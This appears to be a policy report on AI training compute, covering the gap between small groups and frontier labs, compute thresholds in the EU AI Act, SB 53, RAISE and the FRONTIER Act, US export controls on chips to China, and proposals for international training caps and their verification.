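Some methods help large labs more than small groups. Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves more compute the larger the training run. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed at 10²² FLOP, and the saving doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. It would then cut the compute needed by a factor of four for a small group at 10²⁴ FLOP and by a factor of eight for a lab at 10²⁶, so the gap in effective compute between them would grow from 100-fold to 200-fold. The small group might also overlook such a method, because the benefit would be modest at the scales it could test.

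### Private models and faster research

Published lags compare released models, but Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's internal index. Anthropic's released models gained about 1.9 points a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, so a 6.9-point lead is three to four months of progress, or less at the faster pace of 2026. If Anthropic had a similar lead when it released Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro was four to six months behind at release instead of two.

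Large labs also use AI to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute.

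The size of the effect is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The tests mostly cover well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers.

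Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line is worth as much as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree.

Small groups can also use AI for research, since anyone can pay for released models. Large labs gain an advantage only from what others can't get, such as unreleased models or far more computing power to run them. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of this advantage. If a private model triples researchers' output and the public one doubles it, the lab's software progress is 1.5⁰·⁵⁵ = 1.25 times as fast as with the public model. That advantage could compound if faster progress also produces better private models.

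Faster progress at the frontier also makes a lag measured in days harder to interpret. If the leaders improve twice as fast, a follower 8 points behind has a lag of two months instead of four, even though its model is just as far behind in ability. Comparisons of the lag over several years should therefore include the gap in points as well.

### Where small groups lead anyway

Universities have repeatedly been ahead of the large companies on methods. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh introduced RMSNorm and byte-pair encoding for language models, researchers at the University of Freiburg introduced AdamW, and a team based mainly at Stanford wrote FlashAttention, all without needing a frontier model.

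On narrow tasks, small groups have the best chance of leading where they have data or expertise that large labs lack or don't use. For example, Apertus 1.5 beat a larger European model at translating into Sursilvan, but the comparison didn't include the best closed models, so it doesn't show whether Apertus 1.5 beats them too. A group that claims to lead on a narrow task should test the current closed models on it, and repeat the test when new ones come out.

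Small groups have their clearest lead in open science. The random-reward experiments on Qwen and the retests of published reasoning models depended on models that anyone could download and train further. Ai2 also publishes Olmo's training data, so researchers can check whether it contains a test question. Closed labs may run similar experiments internally, but outsiders can't repeat them.

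## Legal thresholds set in training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Lawmakers wanted these thresholds to cover the large labs and exempt everyone else, but most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the states' threshold, while a start-up with 4,000 H100s can exceed the EU's in 73 days of training.

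### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators who want to examine risky models before release have to identify them when nobody can yet count a model's users or test what it can do. The developer can already estimate training compute at that stage from the planned parameters and tokens. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is therefore the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who trains with less compute to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker, less risky model.

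More compute also costs more, so a high threshold doesn't cover developers who can't afford to reach it. At October 2026 prices, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only a first filter. A developer that crosses it should notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

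Their recommendation to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They made it because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, although they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since then. A recital in the EU's AI Act takes a broader approach and counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together.

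### What the laws require

The EU has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. At the lower level, the developer has to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. The EU AI Act also exempts models that serve only scientific research.

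The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Exceeding the compute threshold doesn't guarantee that regulators hear about problems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame.

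A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million before the bill passed. Start-ups that cross 10²⁶ operations still have the transparency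 and incident-reporting duties, though Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups when it endorsed SB 53.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The original text defined a large developer by its spending on training compute, but the agreed changes use $500 million in revenue instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how severe the incident is.

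The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 also excluded accredited universities engaged in academic research. The exemption makes little practical difference at present, because a campus cluster of 500 H100s would need 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A university should still check the amended text before relying on it.

### Four training runs under these rules

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
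|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster, 500 H100s for 100 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties, unless the model is only for research | None |
| Start-up, 4,000 H100s for 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Basic and systemic-risk duties | None |
| Fine-tune of an open-weight model | 2.5 × 10²¹ added | No developer duties | None if the original took under 10²⁶ |
| Frontier model | Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Basic and systemic-risk duties | None for this model |

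The EU column assumes that the developer offers the model in the EU.

The campus cluster passes the lower EU threshold after six days, using about $190,000 of rented H100 time. If the university releases the weights under an open-source licence, it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. These requirements add little work for projects such as Apertus and Olmo, which already document their data.

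**The start-up** is so close to 10²⁵ FLOP that its utilisation determines which duties it has. At 40 per cent utilisation it crosses the threshold on day 73 of its 100-day run, while at 29 per cent it finishes just below. Generating synthetic data can also push a team over the threshold. A team that pretrains with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another quarter of that amount to generate training text reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the team should calculate its total compute before training starts.

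The fine-tune in the table is the size of DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B. Hardly any small group will reach the one-third limit with a large model. A third of the estimated compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the campus cluster delivers in 100 days. Even the much more ambitious work of turning V3's base model into R1 stayed below the limit, because DeepSeek used at most 5 × 10²³ FLOP for it, or about 15 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. If an outside company had done that work, it would not have become the model's developer under the guidelines, even though R1 nearly matched o1 in mathematics.

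**The frontier model** is subject to the full EU duties but to none under the state laws. Its developer may count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but California requires transparency reports only for models above the compute threshold. Anthropic says it already publishes detailed system cards for its models, so the public loses little for now, but no state law would require Anthropic to continue.

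### Capable models below the line, small developers above it

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate in both directions as methods and chips improve. If training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 will be as capable as one trained with 9 to 36 times as much compute using late-2026 methods, but SB 53 would still not cover the 2028 model.

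A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs $19 million, which a start-up can already afford. If computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, the same run will cost about $11 million by the end of 2028, though rising H100 rents could delay that fall.

Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 how many models would cross each line. At that time about 30 public models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two had taken more than 10²⁶. Their forecast has three steps:

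1. They project the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case.
2. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to serving users.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

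| Line | Models by the end of 2028, median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year, so a regulator that hires only enough staff for the current number will soon have too few.

These counts cover models worldwide, and the number the EU regulates will be different. Some Chinese developers may never offer their models in Europe, and the Act may not cover image and video generators. But some companies that modify a model will legally count as its developer. The forecast also relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so it probably understates the total above 10²⁵ FLOP.

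The forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ now looks too high. It assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into models close to the largest size, but Anthropic stayed below 10²⁶ for most of its 2026 releases. If other labs did the same, the state laws will cover far fewer models than lawmakers expected and will leave out some of the best.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

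In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI describes three problems with measuring training compute. Google DeepMind has a stake in how governments set compute thresholds, but the article's examples come from published models and are easy to check.

Some kinds of training improve a model far more per FLOP than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond at its highest setting, while GPT-4o scored 48. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which likely took less than a tenth of the compute of pretraining. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the score. A law that counts all FLOP equally would assign the two models almost the same training compute.

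Developers also use a lot of compute outside the training run. In distillation, the usual count includes only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. The usual count also leaves out compute for reward models. Even the EU's broader definition may miss some of this work. Moonshot had models build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it isn't clear whether the definition's "synthetic data generation" includes that.

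The third problem arises after training. A model can do much more with a web browser and a programming environment than without them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives Claude such tools without adding any training FLOP.

Regulators could fix part of the second problem with a longer list of what to count, but developers would then need records of every model that helped make another. No list would fix the other two problems. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because the developers that spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the most capable models.

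### The 2026 dispute in Washington

The US has had no federal compute threshold in force since January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. That order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two competing proposals would replace the state laws.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds two tests of a company's size. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates.

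| Developer | Trained a model above 10²⁶ | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Yes | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Yes | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Yes | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

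Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. However, the bill's size tests apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend $100 billion and have no obligations under the bill if each of its models stayed below that threshold. If it had trained one larger model, it would have to write a safety framework, but only for models above the threshold, and Commerce could not suspend the others.

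The bill's wording also leaves unclear whether it covers small groups that fine-tune a large model. Its compute total combines the original training run with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company released the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a start-up that spent $5,000 fine-tuning it might count as having trained a frontier model. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since the start-up would have done only a tiny part of the training. A rule like the EU's one-third test would settle the question.

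In June 2026 Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz (2026) reported. It then turned its proposals into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, which Politico published on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

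Sacks is right that the threshold will cover more start-ups, but he exaggerates how many. The start-up with 4,000 H100s is already slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP, and more will follow as computing gets cheaper. But most start-ups that work with AI never pretrain a large model. Even the forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is worldwide, and many of those models will come from the same few labs. Adding a revenue or spending test to the compute threshold would exempt most of the start-ups that do cross it.

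Advocates of stricter rules attacked the draft for other reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that before blocking a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer and its users, and that outside evaluators would need no licence. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

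The comparison is less clear for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a fast way to suspend frontier models but wouldn't count these as frontier models. Anthropic's draft would cover them, but its procedure is slow and difficult. Few people could have noticed this in October, before Anthropic disclosed how little compute it used to train most of its 2026 models. Anthropic presumably knew when it wrote the draft, so its lower threshold is some evidence that it didn't write the bill purely to protect itself. But a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also burden smaller competitors.

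*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company would rewrite the section that overrides state laws. He also said the levels of harm came from California law and probably need another look. Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, and argues that the government has to be able to stop a model that could do irreversible damage before arguing the case in court.

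### Alternatives to a fixed line

Lawmakers could set the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning also project how many models would exceed such a threshold, and find a steady 14 to 16 a year until 2028. Regulators could plan for that number, and small developers would remain exempt as the leaders' training runs grew. But a rising threshold makes it easier for efficient models to fall below it. The largest known run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵. If the next record were 1.5 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶, and models between those two thresholds would no longer be covered. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies seldom publish.

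The line could instead fall as methods improve. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried a version of this. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a draft covered models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if their developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model above that line. In today's FLOP, the equivalent line is

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

where g is the yearly gain in training efficiency and t is the number of years since 2024. After two years it is 1.1 × 10²⁵ if g is 3, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ if g is 6. This would catch the efficient frontier models, but it would also catch the start-up with 4,000 H100s, and by 2027 it could reach the campus cluster.

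Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless as a reason to raise it. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years but only lets officials raise its threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it, which is a poor fit for a technology whose training efficiency improves several-fold a year.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply frontier rules to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount, and focus on how the company manages its risks. Spending separates large labs from small groups much better than FLOP does. A Claude model below 10²⁶ took at most seven times as much compute as the start-up's run, while Anthropic spends about 800 times as much a year as a group with $50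 million. A threshold of $1 billion over three years would be well above the roughly $150 million a small group spends in that time and well below what a large lab spends.

A spending test would also have covered DeepSeek if SemiAnalysis's disputed estimate, which works out to about $1.9 billion over three years, is right. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below every compute threshold except the EU's lower one.

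Spending is harder to check from outside than compute, because private companies don't publish their accounts and could dispute which costs count as development. A newly funded company might also train a powerful model before three years of its spending add up to the limit. Revenue is easier to audit, but it is a weaker indicator of risk. DeepSeek operated for years without needing revenue, and under the FRONTIER Act a company with $40 million in revenue would not count as large, however much it spent.

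| Trigger | Known before training? | Frontier model just under 10²⁶ | Start-up with 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Covered | Covered, narrowly |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest run | Only if that run is public | Depends on that run | Not covered |
| Equal to 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Estimate only | Covered | Covered |
| $1 billion in development spending over three years | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
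| $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Covered if from a large lab | Not covered |
| Dangerous ability in tests | No | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to control. They would detect a dangerous model from a small developer, which a spending test would miss. But a regulator can't run them until the model exists, a poor test can fail to detect an ability, and new tools may give a model abilities it lacked when it was tested. Testing every fine-tuned model would also be impractical, so the regulator still needs some way to choose which models to test.

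Company spending would be a better first filter than training compute, with capability tests used to decide which safeguards each model needs. Compute would still be useful as a second trigger, to cover a company that trains an unusually large model before its spending reaches the limit. The FRONTIER Act already defines development spending and counts affiliates together, so the change would be small. The bill now requires a company to meet the spending limit and have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the change would let it qualify through either one.

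## Export controls and monitoring of chips after DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 of Nvidia's weakened H800 chips. Export controls probably can't stop a well-funded company from completing one training run of that size, but they can limit how many experiments it runs and how many customers it serves, which affects how good its later models are. An international cap on training would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find every run above the cap, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a run needs.

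### Did the controls fail?

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the restrictions may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there are learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. It adds that overly broad controls cost American companies sales and do little for the US lead.

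DeepSeek's efforts to work around the H800's slow links fit this argument. But mixtures of experts, latent attention and GRPO save compute or memory on any chip, so DeepSeek had good reasons to use them anyway. Barnett credits DeepSeek with 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3, but warns that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs can use them on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

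V3 is poor evidence that the controls failed, because the original rules allowed the H800. The United States banned its sale to China a year later through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's H800s probably shipped before the ban. V3 therefore shows that the first version of the rules was too weak to prevent a run of this size, but not what a company can do when it can't buy such chips at all.

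Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. DeepSeek had trouble finding chips to buy after raising $23 billion, which suggests this was still true in 2026.

Export controls mostly limit the computing available for work other than final training runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10 per cent of their time for final runs. If controls leave it with 10,000 chips, it can still do the same final runs, but they will occupy every chip all year, leaving none for experiments or customers. In practice, the company would cut back on final runs, experiments and customer service alike.

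Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries, because many past innovations needed little compute. The initial discoveries may have needed little, but failed experiments and later tests in large models probably take far more.

### Amodei's case for controls

Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, days after R1 came out. He argued that if a new method halves the cost of a given ability, companies will spend the same money or more on a better model rather than buy fewer chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

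American companies would have those chips. Amodei thought that if China had them too, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and perhaps take the lead. If China didn't have them, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. The controls could serve this purpose even if DeepSeek got tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

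Amodei was right that a leading developer needs an enormous number of chips. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A single training run needs far fewer, as the Claude models of 2026 show.

He may have underestimated smuggling. SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), though outsiders can't easily check the figure. That is about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, worth at least $27 billion, or a smaller number of faster chips.

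Chinese models have also stayed close to the frontier. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the lag had shrunk from 6–8 months to nearly "a matter of weeks" (reported in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). He measured it just after a release, when the lag is shortest. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in December, whereas the simple lag formula from earlier predicts 11 months for a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader. Distillation, rented chips and tuning for popular benchmarks may each explain part of the difference.

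The controls could matter more in the next few years. Epoch AI expects American labs to get data centres with millions of GPUs while Chinese companies struggle with export controls and less advanced domestic chips. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, though smuggling and cloud rental could change that. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

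### US rules up to December 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell some chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. The rule limits a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to American customers, and requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

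Chinese companies could avoid the limits on buying chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

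Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 that is

989 × 16 = 15,824

so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. V3's cluster was 2.7 times as large. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 760 H100s could still repeat V3's pretraining in about five months.

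A company could also try to rent just under the limit in several places and train across them. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, including through digital links. But with methods like DiLoCo, the sites need to exchange data only occasionally, and each operator may not know that its customer is also renting from others.

Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China but keep serving users from abroad, since serving is easier to divide among small data centres.

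The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but a university in Singapore or a Brazilian project to train a national model needs a licence and should allow time to get one.

The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) had recommended combining limits on compute with export controls on some trained models. Chip limits alone can't prevent people from downloading and adapting open-weight models.

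### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training can spread an ability without removing the leaders' advantage. They describe two effects:

- **Access effect.** Reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it.
- **Performance effect.** A given budget produces a better model over time, and this benefits large developers too.

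They express performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts it into operations at current chip prices, and f_a converts those operations into performance with current methods. Both functions improve over time.

Suppose an ability requires a $600 million training run today, efficiency improves sixfold a year, and three developers have constant budgets and equal access to new methods. The lower rows of the table show each developer's budget divided by the cost of the ability at the time. A developer can afford the ability once this figure reaches 1.

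| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ability | $600 million | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Large lab, $200 million | 0.33 | 2 | 12 | 72 | 432 |
| Start-up, $20 million | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 43 |
| University, $1 million | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 2.2 |

The lab gains the ability 15 months before the start-up and about three years before the university. By the fourth year all three have it, but the lab can afford a run 200 times as large as the university's. If the lab doubled its spending every year, its final figure would be about 6,900 instead of 432. Private methods would widen the gap further.

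Smaller developers catch up if better performance stops being useful. For instance, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps with that task.

What export controls achieve depends on the danger. In a contest such as cyberattack against cyberdefence, a country can benefit from staying ahead even as its rival improves. But if models gain an ability that better models can't defend against, perhaps helping to design a biological weapon, limiting chips only delays the spread of that ability.

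In March 2024, Scharre projected that by 2027 a country without newer chips would pay about ten times as much for the same training, but could still match frontier models after a delay of two to three years. He assumed that training efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which would offset the tenfold cost in about 28 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, offsetting it takes 15 months. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread, and large developers to test their models for such abilities and share what they find.

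### Proposals to cap training everywhere

Export controls leave American labs free to train as much as they like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit every developer in the countries that join:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

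It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents to be kept in monitored facilities. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit helps enforce the training limit. The limits are very strict by current standards and would prohibit new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

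*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and use export controls to pressure countries outside it. Hardware would report its computation directly to the agency, which could lower the limit on computation when algorithms improved.

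Barnett considers caps on compute as low as 10²¹ FLOP a month, roughly what one H100 delivers, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The proposed international agreement therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested a voluntary limit. As Kaplan describes it, labs would agree on levels of pretraining loss and pause at each one until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. This limit would account for gains in pretraining efficiency. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and outside inspectors can count a company's chips far more easily than they can measure its models' loss.

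### How many chips would a hidden run need?

The table gives the number of H100s for one final run at 40 per cent utilisation, with 16-bit arithmetic and no interruptions.

| Size of run | 100 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 80 | 27 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,170 | 320 | 110 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 800 | 270 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 8,000 | 2,700 |

The numbers fall by a factor of 2.5 with Blackwells, and 8-bit arithmetic could reduce them by up to another half. They double if utilisation is 20 per cent.

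A one-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would draw about 11 megawatts, and a 100-day run about 41. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the shorter run, but neither would stand out among ordinary data centres. The one-year run would use about 8,000 H100s, or 0.04 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Inspectors would need an extremely accurate inventory to notice that those chips were missing. If SemiAnalysis is right about the chips that reached China, an inventory would already have a gap more than a hundred times that size.

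A three-year training run uses few chips, but its methods may be three years old when it finishes. The project would probably do better to wait for improvements and then train for a shorter time. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which about 220 H100s could supply in a year.

### Does Anthropic's disclosure undermine verification?

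LessWrong readers began discussing this within hours of Anthropic's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models. The user backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. One of these, Plan A, would publish algorithmic improvements during a pause in AI development, on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, some may escape monitoring.

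A commenter called 2001zhaozhao thought that training takes less compute than people had believed and that better algorithms may also be easier to find. Covert projects would then be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

Nesov replied that the answer depends on the compute at which the more dangerous abilities appear. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that the methods developed since then are three times as efficient. If so, training another model of that level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

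Nesov is right that the disclosure doesn't make verification useless. If the dangerous abilities need 10²⁷ FLOP, a covert project needs 80,000 H100s for a year, which would be much harder to hide than 8,000. But his argument applies only to current methods. If a pause allowed efficiency to keep improving sixfold a year, the same project would need about 2,200 H100s after two years and 370 after three.

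Publishing the methods would make this worse. A covert team would normally have to repeat much of Anthropic's private research before it could train as efficiently, but under Plan A it could read the results. This strengthens the case for keeping efficient training methods secret during a pause, or for shortening the pause.

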